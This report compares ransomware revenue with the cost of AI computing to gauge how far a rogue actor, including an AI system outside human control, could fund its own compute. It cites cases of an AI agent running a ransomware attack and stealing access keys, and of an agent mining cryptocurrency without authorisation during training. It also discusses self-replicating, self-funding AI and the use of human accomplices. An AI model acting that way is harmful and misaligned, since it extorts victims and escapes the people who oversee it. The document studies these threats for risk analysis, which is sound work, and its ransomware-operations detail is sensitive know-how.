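# Ransomware income compared with the cost of frontier AI computing

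## What is being compared, and the argument that rests on it

Ransomware is a form of extortion in which attackers lock a victim's computer systems, steal its data, or do both, and demand money to restore the systems or keep the data private. The business runs almost entirely online, and its finances are the best documented of any online illegal trade. They interest people who worry about AI systems escaping human control, because such a system would also need an income. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, runs on huge numbers of specialised chips. Comparing ransomware income with the cost of these chips gives a rough idea of how much computing power a rogue actor could buy. A rogue actor here is either a criminal group using AI or an AI system acting outside anyone's control, and either would have to fund itself illegally.

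Ransomware income here means what victims pay in a year, not what attackers demand or the damage they do. US financial institutions reported about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments for 2023, the record year, according to *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024*, a study by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit.

### How a ransomware business works

Most large ransomware brands divide the work between an operator and its affiliates, an arrangement with the standard name ransomware-as-a-service. The operator writes the malicious software and runs the websites for negotiation and payment. Affiliates find victims, break into their systems and run the software. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, a 2023 advisory from the US cyber-defence agency CISA, the FBI and foreign partners, defines ransomware-as-a-service as a core group selling access to its software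 for an upfront fee, a subscription, a cut of the profits, or a mix of these.

LockBit was for some years among the most active ransomware groups in the world. On 7 May 2025 an intruder broke into the web panel its affiliates worked from and published the database. Gray, Manatova and colleagues used it to reconstruct the affiliates' workflow in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*. A new affiliate owes a registration fee of $777 in cryptocurrency (though few of the fees appear on the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger) and then generates a version of the ransomware to suit the victim's systems. Affiliates get in by phishing, with stolen passwords or through unpatched flaws. Some buy access from "initial access vendors", who break into networks and sell it.

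Once inside, the software encrypts the victim's files and leaves a note with a link to a chat page for negotiating. A victim may ask for proof that the files can be recovered. Only LockBit's administrator can decrypt them, so the affiliate sends the administrator a few files and waits, sometimes until the next day. Once the two sides agree on a ransom, the victim sends Bitcoin to the affiliate's own address, the affiliate forwards 20% to the administrator, and the administrator hands over the decryption tool. Under most other brands, the ransom goes first to the operator, who then pays the affiliate's share, normally 80%. Victims who refuse to pay may have their stolen data published on a public leak site.

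None of those steps requires a registered company, a bank account or an office. FinCEN found Bitcoin in 97% of reported transactions. Of the reports that identified a communication channel, 67% listed Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The gangs overwhelmingly collected their money in wallets whose keys only they held.

An AI system would have even less of a legal existence than a gang. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that finance themselves, notes that such a system has no identity as a natural person and would struggle to use a bank, but could receive and spend cryptocurrency directly. Software already carries out financial transactions with no human involved (Wu, 2026, *Where AI meets blockchain*). *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats acquiring cryptocurrency as virtually the same as acquiring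 resources. That is plausible for one rented server but less obvious for thousands of chips, since a seller on that scale has more reason to ask who the customer is.

Ransomware gangs are only partly comparable to an AI system. Police can identify and arrest gang members. In February 2024 an international operation seized 34 of LockBit's servers and arrested two affiliates, and that May the authorities identified its administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. An AI system cannot be arrested, but it also cannot sign a lease or collect a chip from a shop in person. It might earn more or less than experienced gangs do, or turn to another kind of theft. Ransomware income is therefore a guide to the scale of the money, but it does not establish a minimum or maximum.

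### Training, inference and compute

Developers produce an AI model by training it. They feed in enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the model's outputs. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, linked by very fast connections and working together for weeks or months. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

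Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question, writing code or breaking into a server. A single task takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training does, but each task adds to the bill. Copies of a model can run on separate machines in different countries, so inference does not need one big site. An actor can also skip training by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented hardware.

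Compute is computing power for AI. The word can refer to a stock, such as the chips in a data centre, or to a flow, such as the chip-hours a customer rents. One chip running for a year supplies 8,760 chip-hours. An actor can get chip-hours by buying chips, renting them, or breaking into someone else's machines.

Chips differ in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A chip that does twice as many calculations per second counts as two. The conversion ignores memory and networking, which matter a good deal in practice, but it makes it possible to add up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

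### Income, profit and savings

A figure for "LockBit's income" could describe the whole brand or only the people who run it. Over the 132 days that the leaked LockBit database covers, Gray and colleagues found 18 ransoms totaling $2,455,578, most of it from a single payment of about $2 million. The commissions they could observe going to the administrator came to $466,143. Both totals are income before expenses. Affiliates have to pay for tools, access and laundering the proceeds, and the administrator has to pay for servers and development, so only what remains can be spent on chips.

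Savings are also distinct from income, because a gang with large savings can make a one-time purchase that a year's income would not cover. The same researchers saw a burst of transactions in April 2025 and traced it to cryptocurrency that affiliates had collected before the new panel existed. Anyone who mistook this for new income would have thought the business was recovering when it was in poor shape.

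### Three kinds of rogue actor

The most familiar rogue actor is a gang that uses AI. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, gives the example of FulcrumSec, a data-extortion group that started around September 2025 and uses AI to gain leverage over its victims. In late June 2026, an AI agent, a model that carries out a chain of actions by itself, conducted an attack. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, a report for the security company Sysdig, assesses it as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from end to end. At one point the agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

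A person still chose the victim and set up the servers for the attack, as Clark explained in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The attack was also a rather dubious way to make money. The agent never stored the encryption key, so paying the ransom could not have brought the data back. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is used as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, though Clark could not tell whether it had. If it did, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

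An AI system earning for itself would have no human operator. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes the same distinction between agents that people deploy on purpose and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The idea of a self-funding system goes back at least to 2023, when, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Google DeepMind and other researchers proposed a cycle in which the system earns revenue, buys resources, copies and improves itself, and earns more with the additional copies. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, earnings first cover running costs and a reserve for bad weeks, and the system rents another machine and starts a copy there only when its savings exceed a set budget.

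There is little evidence that a system could support itself this way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) covers an agent that surprised the Alibaba-affiliated team running it by trying to mine cryptocurrency during training without authorisation. This suggests that a model may try to make money without being asked, but it doesn't show that a model could earn enough to support itself.

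The remaining possibility is an AI system that makes its own decisions but has human accomplices to open bank accounts, register front companies and take delivery of chips. They would want to be paid, and they could be arrested or turn informer. Their tie to the system can be loose. For years, LockBit's affiliates dealt over the internet with an administrator who used a pseudonym, and nothing in the workflow required them to know who the administrator was, or even whether it was a person.

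### Four tests of growth

People who disagree about whether a rogue actor could achieve "meaningful" growth in compute often have different thresholds in mind. There are four to distinguish.

An actor stays in operation if its earnings cover its compute and other running costs month after month, with enough left to replace whatever defenders and police take away. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* calls this the self-sustainability threshold. If a server able to run the model rents for $10 an hour, the actor has to earn about $88,000 a year to pay for each server it keeps running.

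The actor is *expanding in absolute terms* if it has more H100-equivalents this year than last. This can happen without any rise in income, because chips keep getting cheaper relative to their performance. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023.

*Keeping its share of world compute.* The actor's compute grows as fast as everybody else's. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. With a flat income, the actor's purchases would grow only 1.49-fold a year, so its share of new compute would shrink by about 40% annually. To keep that share steady, its income would have to rise by about 68% a year after inflation (2.5 divided by 1.49).

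*Training a frontier model* means that the actor pays for a training run at the level of the leading developers and has the chips to carry it out. Saving up does not help much, because training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. In three years the actor can save at most three years' income, while the price rises about 43-fold. If one year's savings do not cover a frontier run, saving for longer at the same rate will not either, as long as the trend lasts.

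### The niche-player argument

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that AI systems able to copy themselves and adapt in the wild were a neglected threat, serious enough to need a nonproliferation treaty. A natural sceptical reply is that such an actor would remain a niche player. It might survive and do harm, but it would control a small and shrinking share of the world's compute. Spelled out, the reply has four premises:

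1. The criminal market has a ceiling: victims will pay only so much in a year.
2. One actor captures only part of that market.
3. Only part of what the actor captures can become compute.
4. Meaningful growth in compute costs far more than the amount left over.

Conclusion: the actor stays small.

Multiplying the quantities in the first three premises gives the amount one actor can spend on chips each year. With invented round numbers, if victims pay $1 billion a year, one actor takes a tenth of it, and half of that can go on chips, the actor has $50 million a year to spend on them. An error in any one quantity changes the result in proportion, but it overturns the conclusion only if it is large enough to close the gap between that budget and the cost of growth.

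The size of the ransomware market limits an actor's ability to expand, and limits its ability to keep a share of world compute much more. An actor that starts small can expand for years without coming near the limit. But to keep its share of world compute, its income must rise by 68% a year. At that rate, an actor starting with a tenth of the market would need all of it in about four and a half years, if the market itself did not grow.

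Capturing only part of the market also limits expansion, but it matters most for training a frontier model, because the money for that has to be in one place. If ten gangs each have a tenth of the income, none can afford a training run that would take all of it, unless they pool their funds. The premise that one actor captures only part of the market looks weaker for an AI system that copies itself, because the copies might count as a single actor if they cooperate.

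An actor needs to turn money into compute to survive. If it earns well but cannot get its cryptocurrency accepted for a server bill, it stops running. A low conversion rate also reduces every other kind of growth in proportion. But the premise assumes that compute has to be bought. Clark notes that an agent running on stolen access to commercial AI models costs its user close to nothing, and the JadePuffer agent searched the first machine it entered for the keys to such accounts.

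The premise about cost depends on which test is used. It is strong for training a frontier model, and on current trends it gets stronger every year. If the test is staying in operation, the premise would mean that an actor with millions of dollars cannot keep a few rented servers running, which is hard to believe. So even if the argument succeeds for frontier training, it can still fail for survival. For expansion, and for holding a share of the world's compute, the answer depends on the actual sums.

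## What ransomware earns in a year

Ransomware gangs don't publish financial accounts, so analysts estimate their income from payments recorded on public blockchains, reports that US financial institutions file with the Treasury, and the case files of firms that negotiate for victims. These sources are all incomplete, in different ways.

### Counting the payments

The best-known estimate comes from Chainalysis, an American company that traces cryptocurrency. Every Bitcoin payment is public, but the ledger records only addresses, which are strings of characters that do not name their owners, so the company has to find out which addresses belong to gangs. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Chainalysis collects them from ransom notes, dark web posts and disclosures by firms that help victims respond to attacks. It then adds up the money those addresses received.

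This method covers the whole world, but it misses any address that nobody has passed on. Marrinan (2026) notes in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that tracing firms publish only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy, so they rarely count a payment wrongly but leave out many real ones. They also have trouble with Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide its transactions. This gap looks small, since the reports FinCEN analysed for 2022 to 2024 contain only 55 payments in Monero, worth $25.8 million.

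FinCEN bases its ransomware figures on the suspicious-activity reports that US law requires financial institutions to file. For incidents in 2022 to 2024, it had 7,395 reports on 4,194 attacks. It removed duplicates and false positives and assigned each payment to the date of the attack. The reports give dollar amounts and usually the name of the ransomware. They omit payments that don't pass through a US institution or that an institution fails to recognise as ransoms. They can also overcount, because they include attempted transactions.

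FinCEN's totals for 2022 to 2024 are inconsistent. Its headline figure for the three years is "more than $2.1 billion", but its yearly figures add up to about $2.45 billion. It gives $1.1 billion for 2023 and $734 million for 2024, and its statement that payments rose 77% in 2023 implies about $620 million for 2022. FinCEN does not explain the difference, so its totals are best treated as accurate to within about 15%.

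Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers on victims' behalf, knows exactly what its clients paid and how many refused to pay. Refusals are hard to learn about from blockchain or bank records. But Coveware sees only the victims who hire it. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from its parent company Veeam, describes the data as "observed casework, not a representative market sample". Coveware publishes averages and payment rates, which nobody can turn into a world total without knowing how many attacks there were. Its figures are most useful for showing how payments change from one quarter to the next.

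### The yearly totals

| Year | Chainalysis, first estimate | Chainalysis, later estimate | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $457 million | $567 million | about $620 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | about $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | about $900 million expected | none yet |

IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* gives the Chainalysis totals of $567 million for 2022 and $1.1 billion for 2023. Chainalysis had already raised the 2022 figure by 24% from its first estimate of about $457 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

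First estimates rise because Chainalysis keeps identifying ransomware addresses after the year has ended. When a victim comes forward or a response firm shares a case, the company can count money that reached the gang months earlier. Chainalysis raised its 2024 estimate by just under 10%. The same increase would take the 2025 figure from $820 million to $900 million. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis (2026) expects the total to approach or exceed that amount.

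The most widely reported finding about 2025, that ransomware income fell by 8%, comes from comparing a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. The first estimates for the two years are almost the same, at $820 million for 2025 and $813 million for 2024. If the 2025 estimate is revised upward as usual, the fall will disappear, and income will have been flat for two years at a level well below 2023.

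Ransomware income has not grown much over a longer period either. IBM's figures imply a total of about $983 million for 2021, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the 2025 total is below those for 2020 and 2021. Since 2020, victims have paid between about $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion a year, with no lasting trend.

Chainalysis's and FinCEN's totals differ partly because of timing. If a gang attacked in December 2023 and collected in January 2024, FinCEN counts the payment in 2023, while Chainalysis, which relies on blockchain records, counts it in 2024. The totals are surprisingly close even though FinCEN leaves out most payments with no American connection. Its total was about 90% of Chainalysis's worldwide total in 2023 and 82% in 2024.

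Far fewer than 80% of the victims are American. Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports a count by the security company Bitdefender in which 1,989 of 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half of 2026, or 43%, hit US victims. If Americans also paid 43% of the money, FinCEN's $734 million would imply a world total of $1.7 billion for 2024, nearly double Chainalysis's figure.

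Several things probably explain a good part of that gap. American companies are often larger and better insured, so they may pay more. Some gangs also concentrated on them. The FBI said in 2023 that nearly three-quarters of the victims of ALPHV, then one of the biggest groups, were in the United States. Foreign victims sometimes pay through American firms, and some of FinCEN's transactions never went through. Even so, Chainalysis is very likely missing a substantial amount as well.

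### More attacks, but no more money

Ransomware gangs name their victims on leak sites, and researchers count the names. Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, reports nearly 8,000 named victims in 2025, a record and 50% more than in 2024. Income stayed flat because a much smaller share of victims paid.

Chainalysis puts the payment rate for 2025 at 28%, possibly the lowest ever. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier rates as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024. (TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives 62.8% for 2024.) If Chainalysis calculates the rate by dividing payments by claimed attacks, the number of payments fell by about a third in 2025 and, since the total paid fell by 8% at most, the average payment rose by a third or more.

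A drop from 64% to 28% in one year is suspiciously steep. Coveware's quarterly payment rate fell much less, from an average of about 30% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. The leak sites may account for some of the difference. Arete, another response firm, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied victims from other groups' sites. Gangs also use the sites mainly to punish victims who refuse to pay, so when more victims refuse, more names appear even if the number of attacks stays the same. Part of the 50% rise in claimed attacks may therefore result from fewer victims paying.

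The payment rate also depends heavily on which victims are counted. Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026) found in a survey that 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, compared with a four-year average of 50%. These victims often need the decryption key to resume work, while those whose data was stolen but not encrypted have less to gain by paying. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that 23% of all victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, but only 19% of those who had suffered data theft alone.

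Five times since 2021, the gang CL0P has exploited a previously unknown flaw in widely used business software, stolen data from as many organisations as it could reach and tried to extort each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about 25% of more than 100 victims paid in the first campaign, which probably earned tens of millions of dollars. In March 2023, close to 20% of 100 to 150 victims paid. Later that year, CL0P hit 2,000 to 3,000 organisations through the file-transfer program MOVEit, and only about 2.5% paid. That was still 50 to 75 payers, more than in the March campaign, but from roughly twenty times as many victims.

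The 2024 campaign affected several hundred organisations, but the stolen data were not very sensitive and Coveware recorded no payments. CL0P was in a stronger position in 2025. It took data from Oracle's business software that were often commercially sensitive, and most victims could not work out what it had taken. The response was still among the weakest of any CL0P campaign. Coveware thinks this is because companies have learned that if they pay, they still have to notify regulators, may still face lawsuits, and cannot be sure the thieves will delete the data.

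Gangs responded to these refusals by going after smaller victims. Corsin Camichel, who runs the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers had moved towards small and medium-sized businesses, expecting them to pay faster. Akira, the most active group in Coveware's cases at the time, attacked many mid-sized companies and demanded relatively little. Its victims paid more often than average, but in small sums. The average payment in Coveware's cases fell 66% in the third quarter of 2025, to $376,941.

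The median payment in Chainalysis's data nonetheless rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes this to gangs focusing on larger victims, but the very low 2024 median may point to a better explanation. FinCEN's median for that year was $155,257, twelve times Chainalysis's, so the blockchain data must contain many tiny payments that banks never report. If many of those disappeared in 2025, the median would jump even if no large company paid more.

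### 2026 so far

Chainalysis released its first total for 2025 at the end of February 2026, so a comparable figure for 2026 is unlikely before early 2027. Until then, the best evidence is quarterly data. The last column of the table below shows the average income per attack, including attacks that earned nothing, which is the payment rate multiplied by the average payment.

| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment | Payment rate | Income per case |
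|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $376,941 | $140,000 | 23% | $87,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $591,988 | $325,000 | 20% | $118,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $680,081 | $300,750 | 23% | $156,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 | 19% | $357,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 | just over 20% | about $210,000 |

Among Coveware's clients, an average case brought in more than twice as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) attributes the first-quarter increase to skilled groups stealing data from large enterprises. The second-quarter jump came largely from one gang, Silent Ransom Group, which phoned law firms pretending to be IT support, and sometimes sent people into their offices, to steal confidential client files. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026),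 a handful of very large payments pulled up the average while the median halved. The overall payment rate that quarter was the lowest on record, and only 15% of victims of data theft alone paid.

Silent Ransom Group's chat logs then leaked, exposing the names of several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecasts that some gangs may return to simpler methods with more predictable results.

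Figures from another negotiating firm point the other way. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that GuidePoint Security handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 18 a year before. The share of its clients who paid fell from half to just under 21%, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. Nine clients paid a total of about $2.2 million in the 2025 quarter and six paid about $1.9 million in the 2026 quarter, so income per case fell by almost half.

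Both firms' samples are too small to show whether the whole market is growing or shrinking. The number of claimed attacks rose modestly. Bitdefender counted 6% more in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 in the third quarter. If gangs earn about as much per attack as they did in 2025, their total income for 2026 will be slightly higher. A few payments as large as those from the law firms could add considerably more, but nothing published so far suggests that ransomware income has multiplied.

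### What the largest groups earn

FinCEN's data also show how much money went to each brand. The table gives each brand's total for 2022 to 2024 and two yearly averages. The first divides the total by three years. The second divides it by the time the brand was active within the period, from its first known attacks to its closure, because several brands started late or shut down early. The active periods are approximate.

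| Group | Reported payments, 2022–2024 | Per calendar year | Active months | Per active year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHV/BlackCat | $395.3 million | $132 million | 26 | $182 million |
| LockBit | $252.4 million | $84 million | 36 | $84 million |
| Royal and BlackSuit | $143.0 million | $48 million | 28 | $61 million |
| Black Basta | $137.7 million | $46 million | 33 | $50 million |
| Akira | $120.9 million | $40 million | 22 | $66 million |
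| Hive | $96.3 million | $32 million | 13 | $89 million |

FinCEN lists Royal and BlackSuit separately. The table combines them because CISA and the FBI consider BlackSuit a new name for Royal.

These sums come only from US reports, so they understate what a group earned worldwide. Another 429 reports did not name the ransomware.

Estimates by US law enforcement fill some of the gaps. In May 2024 the Department of Justice estimated that LockBit had taken at least $500 million in ransoms since late 2019, or about $110 million a year. The FBI estimated that ALPHV had taken nearly $300 million by September 2023, less than two years after it appeared, or about $160 million a year. The ALPHV estimate is close to the figure from FinCEN's data, as expected, since the group's victims were mostly American.

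Conti, a Russian-speaking group, once dominated the ransomware trade. The FBI estimated that Conti's victims had paid more than $150 million by January 2022. Chainalysis estimated that the group took in at least $180 million in 2021 alone, one of the highest estimates for any group in a single year.

A three-year average can badly understate how much a growing group like Akira now earns. CISA, the FBI and their partners put Akira's proceeds at about $42 million up to the start of 2024 and about $244 million by late September 2025. That is about $200 million in 21 months, or $115 million a year, nearly three times the average in FinCEN's data.

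Income estimates for the other leading groups of 2025 and 2026 rest on their share of attacks. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) attributes 353 claimed attacks in the first quarter of 2026 to Qilin and 202 to a newer group, The Gentlemen. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 listed victims in the same quarter, so Qilin had about a sixth of them. Qilin's share of Coveware's cases was lower, at 8%. If ransomware earns $900 million a year in total, these shares would give Qilin between $70 million and $150 million. The Gentlemen would earn between $55 million and $85 million, using Coveware's 6% for the third quarter as the lower share.

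These estimates are weak because they assume that every attack earns the same amount. Akira had 34% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025. A third of total ransomware income would be about $300 million a year, well over twice what official figures suggest Akira was earning. A group that attacks many small companies can have a large share of the cases but a much smaller share of the money.

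A leading group can also be very small. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) describes a leak from The Gentlemen that revealed a core team of about nine people, supported by affiliates and tools built with AI assistance.

### How concentrated the trade is, and how long a leader lasts

FinCEN identified 267 varieties of ransomware in its three years of reports. The ten highest-earning varieties took in about $1.5 billion, or 60% to 70% of the money, depending on which of FinCEN's totals is right. ALPHV alone accounted for 16% to 19%.

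The trade has since become less concentrated. The largest named group accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025, then 13%, 12% and 6% in the first three quarters of 2026. Coveware's separate "lone wolf" category, for individuals and very small teams, reached 17% in the second quarter of 2026. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten leading groups' share of all activity fell below half in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest concentration Check Point has seen. Chainalysis cites a count of as many as 85 active groups.

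The market looks less scattered in Arete (2026), where Akira, Qilin and INC Ransom together made up more than a third of the firm's cases in the first half of 2026. Each negotiating firm has its own clients, and one busy campaign can change its figures a great deal. The largest group probably now takes 5% to 15% of the money, somewhat less than ALPHV did.

Leading ransomware groups don't last very long, with a median of slightly over two years for the six groups described here. Conti lasted about two years before it shut down in May 2022. Hive ran for about nineteen months until the FBI and European police took over its servers in January 2023. ALPHV lasted a little over two years, Black Basta almost three years, and RansomHub, a major brand of 2024, only fourteen months. LockBit ran for about four years before the police operation of February 2024.

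The median excludes groups that are still operating. Google Cloud's security researchers say Qilin and Akira took the place of LockBit, ALPHV, Black Basta and RansomHub as those groups declined. Qilin has operated since 2022 and Akira since early 2023, so both have already outlasted most of their predecessors. A leading group therefore lasts roughly one to four years and earns $150 million to $500 million in total.

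A ransomware brand may return after a collapse without recovering its income. LockBit was back in fourth place in the first quarter of 2026, with 163 listed victims, but the ransoms in its leaked affiliates' panel work out to only about $7 million a year, roughly 6% of its earlier average. A crew may also outlast its brand and keep the money it saved under the old name. Royal's crew, for example, carried on as BlackSuit.

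### Low, central and high figures

A reasonable low estimate of ransomware's total yearly income is $800 million, since Chainalysis has already traced slightly more than that for 2025. The central estimate is $1 billion, based on an expected revision of the 2025 total to $900 million plus a modest amount for payments that will never be traced. If Americans pay 43% of ransoms, FinCEN's totals imply worldwide payments of $1.7 billion for 2024 and about $2.6 billion for 2023. Both are probably too high, because American victims seem to pay more than that share, so the high estimate is $2 billion.

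The low figure for a top group's income is $50 million a year. The leader of a fragmented market would earn that much with a 6% share, and it is close to Black Basta's income in US reports. The central figure is $100 million because LockBit and Akira each averaged slightly more than that worldwide, according to official estimates. The high figure is $200 million, a little above the best estimates for Conti and ALPHV.

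| Payments by victims per year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trade | $800 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| One top group | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |

These are gross sums, before the operator and affiliates divide the money or pay any costs.

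## How much of a ransom could be spent on computing

A single ransom of $1 million can illustrate how much of a gang's income might be left to spend on chips. That was about the average payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026, and two and a half times the median.

### The affiliate's share

The operator usually takes 20% of a ransom and the affiliate 80%, so the operator receives $200,000 of a $1 million ransom. The US Department of Justice alleges that LockBit's administrator received at least $100 million in all. The administrators of Nefilim, a smaller group, also charged 20%, according to *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* (Greig, 2026).

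One court case comes close to the $1 million example. In 2023, three Americans who worked in cybersecurity became ALPHV affiliates and extorted about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim. The US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* states that the administrators' share was 20% and the three men split the rest. That is about $240,000 for the administrators and $320,000 for each affiliate.

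These splits are visible on the blockchain because the address that receives the ransom sends it to two wallets in an exact proportion. In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) used the chats to trace the group's money and found 17 Conti ransom addresses with such a split. The group kept 20% of each ransom at nine of them and between 5% and 40% at the others. Ryuk, which the same people ran before Conti, most often kept 35%.

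The operator may keep less than a fifth of a large ransom. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) presents a public dataset of more than $900 million in ransom payments and finds that the affiliate's percentage tends to rise with the size of the ransom. An affiliate who can break into a rich company can presumably bargain for a larger share.

### Access, staff and servers

Affiliates who don't break into networks themselves buy access from a broker. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian broker who supplied the Yanluowang group, charged $1,000 up front and usually 15% to 20% of the ransom. Cyber Daily's *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (2025) reports that he received about $94,000 and $162,000 from two ransoms totalling $1.55 million. At that rate, an affiliate would pay a broker about $165,000 out of a $1 million ransom.

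Most access is far cheaper. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to the company Darkweb IQ, cited by The Record. Much of this cheap access is of limited use. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found higher asking prices and more focus on large organisations in the second half of 2025. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, less than 2% of the total it traced in ransoms.

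A gang also has to pay for access to victims who never pay. Volkov had at least eight confirmed victims, two of whom paid, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. If one victim in five pays and each access costs $439, a gang spends about $2,200 on access for each ransom it collects. A reasonable central estimate is $20,000, in line with Chainalysis's total, and a high estimate is $200,000, which assumes a broker takes a fifth of the ransom.

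The Conti leak is the best evidence on wages. Gray and colleagues labelled each of the 666 Bitcoin addresses in the chats by purpose. Addresses for salaries had received $21.9 million, those for reimbursements $3.8 million, and those for both $5.4 million. The total is about $31 million over roughly 20 months, or $19 million a year. The security company BreachQuest analysed the same leak and found only $6 million for a year of salaries, tools and services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year*.

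Wages were low. One manager listed a team of 81 people who cost $146,294 a month, an average of about $1,800 each. Krebs on Security (2022) likewise found that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Conti recruited some of them through ordinary Russian job sites, and these recruits did not know who their employer was or what it did.

The share of its income that Conti spent on these costs depends on which income estimate is right. The researchers identified $77.9 million in ransoms paid to Conti itself, excluding money left over from Ryuk, and expenses would be 40% of that. But they missed many ransoms. The FBI's estimate of more than $150 million by January 2022, repeated in the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026), lowers the share to about 21%. If Conti collected $180 million in 2021, as Chainalysis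 estimated, annual costs of $6 million to $19 million were 3% to 10% of income.

Even 21% is probably too high. A group that kept 20% of $150 million in ransoms would have received $30 million, so spending $31 million would have left it with no profit. Some of the "salaries" were probably profits, since one manager received $1.2 million. A fair central estimate of the cost of staff and servers for a $1 million ransom is $100,000, with a range of $30,000 to $200,000.

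### Laundering and seizures

Gangs can pay wages and commissions in Bitcoin, as Conti did. Spending the rest on legal goods is harder, because investigators can trace the coins and legitimate sellers don't want the proceeds of a crime. The need to launder the money, or hide where it came from, is the main practical constraint on using ransoms to buy computing.

Even experienced criminals make mistakes at this stage. People in the Conti leak sent more than $7 million to two exchanges that check customers' identities, which gave investigators a way to trace them. But the laundering business is large enough to handle ransoms. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The ransoms Chainalysis traced that year were about 1% of that sum.

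Launderers' fees are the least documented cost in the chain. The calculation below assumes that launderers take 10% of what remains after wages and commissions, with a range of 5% to 20%. An AI system might pay towards the upper end, since it could do little if a launderer kept the money.

Police also recover some ransoms. Since 2020 the Justice Department's computer-crime section has obtained court orders for the return of over $350 million to victims. Chainalysis's estimates of ransomware payments for 2020 to 2025 total about $5.4 billion, so the orders equal roughly 6% of the ransoms. The orders cover every kind of cybercrime, which makes 6% too high for ransomware, but they leave out recoveries by other countries. On average, criminals probably lose about 5% of their ransoms this way, and almost certainly between 2% and 10%. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), a study of 13,500 ransom payments,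 offers one reason why police recover so little, which is that organised groups launder their money in ways that make it difficult to recover.

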